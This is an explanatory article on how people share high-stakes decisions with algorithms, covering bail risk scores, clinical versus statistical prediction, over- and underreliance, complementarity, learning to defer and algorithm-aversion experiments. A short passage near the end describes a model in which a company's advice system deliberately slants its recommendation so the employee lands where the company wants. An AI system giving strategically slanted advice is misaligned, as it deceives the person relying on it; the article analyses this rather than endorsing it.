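# How people and algorithms share high-stakes decisions made under uncertainty

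## What it means to share a decision with an algorithm

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a person decides a case with an algorithm's forecast, score or recommendation available to them. Judges, doctors, social workers and soldiers now work this way. They can follow the algorithm or depart from it, and they must choose before anyone knows how the case will turn out.

Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, are a well-documented example. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before the person can leave jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for a random selection of cases. The PSA uses the arrested person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing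 a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with facts about the county, including how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

That recommendation is *algorithmic advice*, meaning a forecast, score or recommendation that a statistical model or AI system gives to the person making the final decision. A decision that departs from it is an *override*. The Dane County judge overrode the recommendation in roughly a quarter of the cases in which he or she saw it. A judge may have good reason to do so, such as *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm does not have. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, gives expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. It also lists things that sway judges but predict little, such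 as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Judges probably find it hard to tell which of these influences are useful.

Bail decisions are high-stakes because errors can do serious harm that often cannot be reversed, such as an unnecessary week in jail or an assault by someone the judge released. They are uncertain because the judge must decide before the outcome is known. Medical decisions can be high-stakes and uncertain in the same way. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes an experiment in which people imagined having a tumour that might stay benign or might spread and kill them. They had to choose between surgery now and a year of waiting, and either choice could prove a terrible mistake.

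Under uncertainty, a good decision can have a bad outcome. A judge who releases ten people, each with a one-in-ten chance of reoffending, should expect about one of them to reoffend, and that new offense does not show that releasing the person was wrong.

The example makes the large assumption that one in ten is the right number. The odds are known at a roulette wheel, but not for the first use of a new weapon or for a disease nobody has seen before. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called known odds "risk" and unknown odds "uncertainty". Algorithmic forecasts fall between the two. A 10% forecast gives real odds only if about 10% of the people who receive it go on to reoffend, a property statisticians call calibration, and only if the next defendant resembles the earlier ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools publish any measure of calibration,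 so a precise-looking percentage may rest on odds that nobody has checked.

### Prediction and judgement

Even perfect odds would not settle what to do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action $x$ from a set $X$. The payoff $u(x,\theta)$ depends on the action and on an unknown state of the world $\theta$, for instance whether a card payment is fraudulent. A prediction is a signal $s$ that narrows down the likely states, and the decision-maker then solves

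$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s),$$

where $F(\theta \mid s)$ is the probability distribution over states, given the signal. Textbooks usually take $u$ as known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption, and they call the work of finding out $u$ *judgement*: deciding what matters and how much in a particular case, as distinct from predicting what will happen.

Their card-fraud example shows why the separation matters. A bank that knew whether a payment was honest or fraudulent could approve or refuse it with hardly any thought about the harm a mistake would do. Once the bank is unsure, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and a better fraud forecast supplies neither figure. The same is true in radiology. A program might give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant.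 Whether to operate then depends on how much an unnecessary operation would harm this patient and how much a missed cancer would.

Better prediction can be worthless without judgement. In the simplest version of Agrawal and colleagues' model, a safe action yields a payoff $S$ and a risky one yields either $R$ (more than $S$) or $r$ (less than $S$), depending on the state. Someone who has not worked out which payoff the risky action yields in each state thinks it has a chance $v$ of yielding $R$ in every state. If $vR + (1-v)r \le S$, that person chooses the safe action whatever the forecast. Agrawal and colleagues also show that prediction and judgement are complements, each making the other more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

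The *decision threshold* links prediction to judgement. It is the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs of each kind of error. For example, a court might set the threshold for a high risk of reoffending at 20%, 35% or 45%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, which seems right because more data on defendants would not settle it. The choice also depends on *risk tolerance*, which is how much uncertainty about the outcome a decision-maker accepts for a better expected result. *Risk aversion* is its opposite.

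In Dane County the three scores are predictions, but the formula that turns them into a recommendation also includes the county's judgement about how much misbehaviour to tolerate. A judge who overrides the recommendation may believe that the scores are wrong about this defendant, or may accept the scores but care more than the county does about jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. Overrides are hard to interpret because the court file looks identical in both cases.

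In their model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do judgement, reasoning that an AI had no way to work out a person's utility function. They do not test this assumption, but researchers have since begun to test a similar one by fitting language models to the way particular people decide.

### Forms of sharing

One of the main ways to divide the work is *advice*. At a bank, for example, an analyst sees a fraud model's score for each payment and decides what to do. An AI can also advise without recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that only supplies analysis and one that plays devil's advocate.

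Under a *default*, the model's choice takes effect unless the analyst steps in. The analyst has the same formal power as before, but doing nothing now counts as agreement, even when the analyst is busy or out of the room.

The bank could instead let the model decide the clear payments and pass the doubtful ones to the analyst. Computer scientists call this triage. It saves a lot of work, but the analyst never sees the payments the model decided, so they can't catch a confident mistake among them.

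The last form is *delegation*, in which the algorithm makes the decision and no person decides the individual case. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of self-driving vehicles, which collect data, predict what is around them and act without human involvement. People still choose whether to delegate and how the system trades one kind of error against another, but they make those choices in advance and for all cases at once.

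### From parole tables to language models

Research on sharing decisions with algorithms grew out of earlier studies that compared people's predictions with those of formulas. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) say they believe this was the earliest such comparison. Predictions of success on parole based on the count were right 76% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also left an unknown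 number of cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts in their head; in statistical prediction, a formula combines them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the person or better. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception rested on a statistical error and was really a tie. Nearly all the studies were about predicting one of three outcomes (success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis), and Meehl thought it too early for a sweeping generalisation.

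Forty years of further studies mostly strengthened the case for formulas. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as better only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to even. In most of the studies, people had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies in which people did better had no profession or subject in common that might suggest where human judgment is superior.

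*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. People were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16% of the studies it analyzed, depending on the method of analysis. They also did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview. This counts against the idea that private information makes up for people's disadvantage, since an interview is where they would be expected to get it.

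This is strong evidence about prediction, but it doesn't settle who should decide how bad each error is. It also compares people with formulas, whereas today people usually work with a formula's help. Grove and Meehl were impatient with practitioners who claimed to use both methods, because anyone with a file of facts still has to combine them either by formula or by judgment. In one study in Meehl's book, counsellors predicted students' college grades after seeing a formula's prediction. According to Pollock's notes, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. The counsellors' adjustments seem, if anything, to have made the predictions worse. The same study found that the formula helped the weaker forecasters, who did as well as the good ones once they could consult it.

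Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and how having it as an aid affects a person's decisions. A tool can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore its advice.

In court, at least, the tools have changed less than the word "AI" suggests. Most criminal risk instruments in use are conventional statistical scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one deployed system built on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A score of 5 on a six-point scale comes with no argument, but a language model can give reasons for its advice, and more reasons when the person objects. Some workplace decision aids now use language models. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a conversational aid of this kind with an ordinary dashboard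 on industrial tasks. A fluent argument might help someone notice that the advice is bad, or it might make bad advice more persuasive. Fluency also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a language model from 2024 or earlier, put in the judge's place, would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge did.

### Overreliance, underreliance and the rate of agreement

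People can go wrong with advice in two directions. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong when the person could have done better without it. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right and deciding worse as a result. To observe either, experimenters usually have the person answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what can happen when the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right:

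| First answer | Advice | Person keeps first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

If a person's first answer already matches the algorithm's advice, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on that advice. For numerical estimates, researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the algorithm's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, sees the algorithm's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half.

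Three terms describe people's tendencies, not the results of their decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecast to a better algorithmic one, typically after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give advice more weight when it is believed to come from an algorithm rather than a person. These tendencies need not produce bad results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well, although they would comply just as readily when it was wrong.

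How often people agree with an algorithm is easy to measure, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) demonstrates this, and 300 yes-or-no cases can illustrate the point. Suppose the algorithm is right in 200 of them, and the person follows it in 200 and overrides it in 100. If the overrides fall on exactly the 100 cases where the algorithm was wrong, the final decisions are 100% accurate. If they all fall on cases where it was right, only 100 final decisions are correct, an accuracy of 33.3%. The agreement rate is two thirds in both scenarios.

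The same arithmetic exposes a flaw in one common measure of reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate of acceptance, and that some call reliance excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is right. In the example the two rates are equal, so the person's reliance would not count as excessive, even if they overrode only correct advice. Stricter definitions compare how often people accept wrong advice and right advice, or take account of what the person would have decided alone.

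In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge decided without the PSA, and in about 75% when the judge had it. The rate of misclassified defendants did not change.

A more demanding standard is *complementarity*, which means that the person and the algorithm together do better than either does alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that some studies check only whether the person improves with the AI's help. That is a weaker test, because a person can improve a lot and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

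The *selective labels* problem is a further difficulty outside the laboratory, where outcomes are visible only for some decisions. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. An override towards harshness can therefore never be proved wrong in an individual case, while an override towards leniency that goes wrong can be reported in the newspapers.

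Each kind of evidence addresses these problems differently. Theory identifies when following advice should help. Laboratory experiments, on the general public and on professionals such as doctors and nurses, can record a person's first answer and compare the final one with a known truth, but usually little is at stake. Some of them also vary how the work is divided. Randomised trials in courts, hospitals and public agencies involve real consequences, but some outcomes are missing. Administrative records cover far more decisions but lack random assignment, and accident reports describe single decisions in detail but only those that went wrong. Separate experiments test whether a model could represent the person. Some measure language models' own attitudes to risk. Others fit a model to an individual using *decision-maker attributes*, which are measured tendencies, such as risk aversion or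 attention to one's own safety, that describe how someone decides when there is no agreed right answer. Whether a model that matched a person in this way would have judgement or courage is a philosophical question as well as an experimental one.

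## Theory: when a person should follow the advice and when to override it

The decision threshold can be worked out from the costs of the two possible errors. Take a nurse who must decide whether to start treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has sepsis, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $C$ the cost of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment has an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, so it is the better choice when

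$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, then $B = 9$ and $C = 1$, and the threshold is 0.10.

Suppose an algorithm puts a patient's probability of sepsis at 0.08. On that estimate alone, the nurse should not treat. But she notices a sign, such as mottled skin, that is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. This factor of three is called a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds of sepsis by it gives the updated odds. The odds rise from about 0.087 (0.08 divided by 0.92) to about 0.26, which is a probability of about 0.21. That is well above the threshold for treatment, so she should override the algorithm.

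If the algorithm had already used the mottled skin, the same reasoning would be a mistake. The 0.08 would then be the probability for a patient *with* mottled skin, and the nurse would be counting the sign twice. Often the algorithm has used a related sign, such as blood pressure, but not the skin itself. The nurse then needs the likelihood ratio among patients with the same inputs to the algorithm, which is probably less than 3. Here, any ratio above about 1.28 would still take the patient over the threshold. If the forecast had been 0.01, she would have needed a ratio of 11.

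She can work this out only if she sees the probability and knows what went into it, and a bare "do not treat" gives her neither. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, argue that a recommended action may not give people enough to bring in their private information and preferences. They study algorithms that instead pick out a few facts about the case. A "naive" reader takes these facts at face value, while a "sophisticated" one also draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly. They also simulated the choice of facts with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones, and the error was also lower than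 when all 43 were shown. The simulation used equations in place of human readers, so it doesn't show whether people would gain as much.

### The broken leg

Meehl's classic example of when to override a formula is a broken leg. A formula might predict quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula omits broken legs because they are so rare, yet a broken leg is strong enough evidence to outweigh almost any forecast.

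The example also helps with an older objection to statistical prediction. Meehl's 1954 book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it was a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport has a point if somebody knows a relevant fact that sets this delinquent apart, but otherwise 80% is still the best number to act on.

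The usual reply to Meehl's broken-leg example is that people make exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted by CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses cognitive science papers. They concluded that clinicians are more accurate overall when they rely on the formula alone.

Overriding a formula can easily do harm. In a yes-or-no prediction, an override gains one correct answer if the formula was wrong and loses one if it was right, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person picks out. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the person has to find the exceptional cases in which it is wrong more often than right. Learning that someone has just broken a leg is a good enough reason to override a prediction that they will go to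 the cinema tonight, but a bad feeling after an interview probably isn't a good enough reason to override a formula. According to Guo and Spiess's review of the literature, court records show that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm.

This bar applies to accuracy, though, which was not the nurse's goal. She is right to treat at a probability of 0.21, even though she expects the patient not to have sepsis.

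### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an algorithm answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm gets 90 right and the person 80. They agree on 80 questions, where both are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 20, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The algorithm is right on 15 of these and the person on 5. The final score depends entirely on which answer the person chooses in those 20 cases.

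| What the person does in the 20 disagreements | Expected number right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 90 |
| Overrides 5 times, at random | 87.5 |
| Overrides 10 times, at random | 85 |
| Always overrides | 80 |
| Overrides only in the 5 cases where the person is right | 95 |

Complementarity is possible here, but the pair can get at most five more cases right than the algorithm alone. No way of choosing between the two answers can correct the five cases that both got wrong. Each override made at random loses half a correct answer on average. To beat the algorithm, the person has to be right in more than half of their overrides, although they are right in only a quarter of the disagreements. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which Guo and Spiess cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

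Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out more generally when complementarity can occur. They divide cases into groups within which the person's error and the algorithm's error are each constant. In group $i$, which makes up a share $p_i$ of all cases, the person alone has an average error $h_i$, the algorithm has $a_i$, and the person using the algorithm ends up somewhere between the two, with a weight $w_i$ on their own view. It follows that

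$$\text{combined error} - \text{algorithm's error} = \sum_i p_i\, w_i\,(h_i - a_i).$$

When the algorithm is the better of the two on average, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when this sum is negative.

Donahue and colleagues' impossibility results follow from the formula. If the algorithm is at least as good in every group, no term is negative. If the person gives the advice the same weight $w$ everywhere, the sum is $w$ times the person's average disadvantage, which also can't be negative. So under this model, someone who gives the algorithm half the weight in every case will never beat it.

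In their worked example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common kinds of patient. In both scenarios below, the doctors rely more on their own judgment where it is better than the algorithm's.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm | Weight on doctor | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
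| Milder contrast, group 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Milder contrast, group 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.53** |
| Sharper contrast, group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Sharper contrast, group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.45** |

Only the second pair of doctor and algorithm beats the algorithm alone. The averages and weights are the same in both pairs, but the doctor and algorithm in the second have more distinct strengths. In a further scenario, Donahue and colleagues keep the first pair's smaller difference in strengths but let the doctors trust themselves where they are worse than the algorithm. The average error then rises to 0.79, higher than that of either alone.

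Advice that lowers the overall error can be unfair to some patients. In the example with the sharper contrast, the error for patients in group 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the doctor and the algorithm. Some group will always fail to benefit, because complementarity requires at least one group in which the doctor does better than the algorithm. The advice can't improve decisions for that group and may make them worse. If the groups line up with race or sex, patients of one race or sex will gain nothing from the overall improvement and may be worse off.

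The model's most questionable assumption is that the combined error in each group can never be lower than both individual errors. This holds when the person picks one of the two answers, but it can fail for numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the truth is 50, the person estimates 40 and the algorithm estimates 60, their average is exactly right. A fixed weight on advice can therefore work well when the two make independent errors of similar size, and the result about constant weights is not a reason to avoid one in that case.

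### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Two people can get the same score on the 100 cases for different reasons. One follows the algorithm too often, and the other follows it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. The usual way of counting mistakes doesn't distinguish these problems. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance.

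Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this way of counting can lead to contradictions. The person who overrides five times at random, for example, scores 87.5, which is better than they would do alone but worse than the algorithm, so they seem to need to follow it more often. Yet by the usual count, their main problem is following it too often, because 8.75 of their 12.5 expected mistakes come from accepting wrong advice (the five shared errors, plus 3.75 of the disagreements) and only 3.75 from rejecting right advice.

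Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows the odds and picks the better answer each time. They split the person's shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

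Suppose the cases contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to score 95. A person who always follows the algorithm has a reliance loss of five cases and no discrimination loss. Someone who overrides it five times at random follows it 15 times out of 20, which is the ideal reliance level, so their whole 7.5-case shortfall is discrimination loss. Telling that person to trust the algorithm more would raise their score towards 90, but they could exceed 90 only with better clues about when it fails. If the cases contain no such clues, the ideal decision-maker always follows the algorithm and scores 90. The right amount of reliance depends on what the person could know, so the algorithm's accuracy alone doesn't determine it.

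Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI of similar ability. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity. The main estimates of the ideal score are on the high side because they assume someone could have foreseen the outcomes in the data, but Guo and colleagues report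 the same conclusions from a more cautious method.

### Testing for private information

An override based on facts makes sense only if the person has facts that the algorithm lacks. Comparing the person's accuracy with the algorithm's won't reveal whether they do, because a doctor might notice something valuable in conversation with a patient and still predict worse than a formula by weighing everything else badly.

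In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that avoids this problem. They studied 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor could find out by asking.

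The test pairs up patients who are identical on all nine facts. If the doctor admits one and discharges the other, the difference must come from something outside the score, which could be useful information or noise. To tell which, the researchers swap the two decisions in a random half of the pairs, check how well the shuffled decisions fit what later happened, and repeat this a thousand times. If the doctors were adding only noise, their real decisions should fit no better than the shuffled ones. Formally, this tests whether the decision $\hat{Y}$ is independent of the outcome $Y$ given the recorded facts $X$.

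Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of those, the swap would have added errors, because the doctor had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance. The doctors seem to have known something that no algorithm restricted to those nine facts could have used, even though a simple cut-off on the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions.

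This result is weaker than it may sound, because a model with access to the whole medical record might recover much of what the doctors saw. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores the possibility that the decision affects the outcome. The decision might have affected it here, because "needing admission" included receiving an urgent procedure in hospital, and a patient has to be in hospital to receive one. A different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers counted readmissions among the patients sent home, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Finally, extra information is necessary for complementarity but not sufficient, because the doctor or the system still has to combine it with the score properly.

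### Facts and values

The nurse overrode the algorithm because she had seen something. She could instead have accepted the estimate of 0.08 and treated the patient because she thought a missed case was 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, rather than nine times. Her treatment threshold would then be 0.05.

Consider 100 patients like this one, of whom 8 have sepsis. Treating none of them is right 92 times and treating all of them is right 8 times, so the nurse's choice to treat would score very poorly on accuracy. But by her own weights, treating nobody does 152 units of harm (8 missed cases at 19 each) and treating everybody does 92. By the hospital's weights, the figures are 72 and 92, so she is wrong, but by much less than the accuracy score suggests. Accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, which implies a treatment threshold of 0.5 that neither the nurse nor the hospital uses.

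The bleeding patients show the same thing in real data. Alur and colleagues compared the doctors' decisions with what would have happened if the hospitals had admitted everyone above a certain score:

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients needing admission who got it | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
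| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is far more accurate than the doctors, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission. About 42% of patients needed admission, so per 1,000 patients the rule would miss roughly 110 more cases than the doctors and spare roughly 350 people a needless stay. The doctors' approach is better for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, as most people presumably do. But values don't fully explain the doctors' decisions, because the middle rule catches almost as many of the patients who need admission as the doctors do, with fewer beds. The doctors could probably have improved by their own standards too.

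The threshold formula can represent a person's risk tolerance only through $B$ and $C$. Someone who dreads the worst outcome gives a missed case more weight, which lowers their threshold. But the formula does not determine whose $B$ and $C$ should count, so a nurse who replaces the hospital's weights with her own may be exercising judgement or exceeding her authority.

### Learning to defer

So far the person has chosen whether to follow the algorithm, but in triage the algorithm chooses which cases to pass to a person. Rejection learning, an older way to build such a system, trains a model to pass on a case whenever it isn't confident enough. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that this makes sense only if the person is equally good at every kind of case. It gives the example of a skin cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection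 learning, the model would pass these to the doctor, but it should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, the model should also keep more of that group's cases. The paper's alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including those the person makes on the cases it passes on.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every error costs the same. The algorithm should defer on a case with features $x$ when

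$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x),$$

where $Y$ is the truth and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the algorithm's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right on cases that look like this one. A model that is 60% sure should keep the case if the expert gets such cases right only half the time. One that is 95% sure should still give it up to an expert who is right 98% of the time.

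Mozannar and Sontag show that the rule can fail if the model is trained as usual and then compared with a separate estimate of the expert's accuracy. If most patients belong to a group the expert always gets right, and the model can only learn simple patterns, training it on everybody will produce a compromise that does badly on both that group and the remaining patients. The training should instead ignore the expert's group and use all of the model's limited capacity for the others. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) later gave theoretical results on how much performance this two-stage training can lose.

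Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. If the model gives probability $q_y$ to the true answer and $q_\perp$ to deferring, the penalty for a training case is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp,$$

where $m$ is the expert's answer and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The model learns to defer only from cases that the expert got right. Training uses this penalty because a plain count of errors is too hard to minimise directly. The penalty is also "consistent", which, as *Who Should Predict?* (2023) explains, means that the two have the same solution if the model can learn any pattern at all.

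Much of the later work concerns real models, which can't represent every possible decision rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports a 2023 finding that training with Mozannar and Sontag's penalty can miss a perfect division of labour even when the model can represent one. The 2024 paper offers penalties that fix this, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses the harder problem of choosing among several experts with different costs.

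### Assumptions that fail in practice

Learning to defer requires a record of how the expert decided past cases and what the right answers were. Bail records lack the right answers for defendants who were detained, which is the problem of selective labels. Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers because they had trouble finding suitable data on real decisions, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-rays. The method also assumes that the expert's performance stays the same. A radiologist who used to see every scan may perform differently once the algorithm sends them only the hard ones, and then the estimate of their accuracy no longer applies.

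Guo and colleagues assume that the person forms their own view before consulting the AI. But someone who sees the algorithm's forecast of 0.08 first may never form an independent opinion. For the sepsis calculation, the nurse also needs a calibrated forecast, a likelihood ratio that few people at a bedside could state, and a list of the information the algorithm used.

Guo and Spiess assume in their main model that the designer and the user want the same thing. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, drop another common assumption, that the person has a single adviser who reports honestly. An employee may now get a recommendation from the company's system and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If the company can predict the chatbot's answer, it has a reason to slant its advice in the opposite direction.

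Suppose the company wants the employee to settle on 50, which is also the employee's initial estimate, and the chatbot's answer will be 60. The employee weights every source equally and has an even chance of asking the chatbot. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the company's best advice is then about 47. The employee ends up at about 48.5 without the chatbot and about 52.3 with it, so the company misses its target either way. The employee treats the 47 as an honest estimate, so any calculation of when to override it starts from the wrong number.

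## Laboratory experiments with the general public

Many laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice ask people for an estimate before and after they see the advice, often with a small prize for accuracy. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which many psychologists call *weight on advice*:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

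In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. The advice was 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. Someone who first guessed 150 and then settled on 156 moved 6 of the 13 pounds towards the advice, so the weight they gave it was 0.46. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as 0 and a move past it as 1.

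The best weight to put on advice depends on the adviser. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, it is generally best to average their guess with one's own, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. Because people underuse advice even when no algorithm is involved, an experiment in which they underuse an algorithm's advice may show only that they underuse advice in general.

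### Losing faith in a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people which forecaster they would bet on, a blunter measure than how much weight people give to advice. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business-school admissions officers and predicted how real past students had ranked against their classmates. They had eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality, and a statistical model used the same facts.

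One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. A second group made their own forecasts for 15 students and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

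The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so participants would have earned $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Even so, people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage participants from betting on themselves in the same way.

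The result held when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, and they too were generally less likely to choose it. In one of the four studies that tested this, though, the effect in this group was too small to rule out chance.

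The problem was partly that people expected far too much of the model. In the largest airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17. The true figures were about 6 and 2. People who lost confidence in the model after seeing it perform were therefore correcting a mistaken belief. They lost money because they failed to compare the model with the human forecaster. After seeing the model perform, participants were about equally confident in both, and most people with equal confidence bet on the human. They seem to have treated human judgement as the default, and to have switched only if they thought the model was clearly better.

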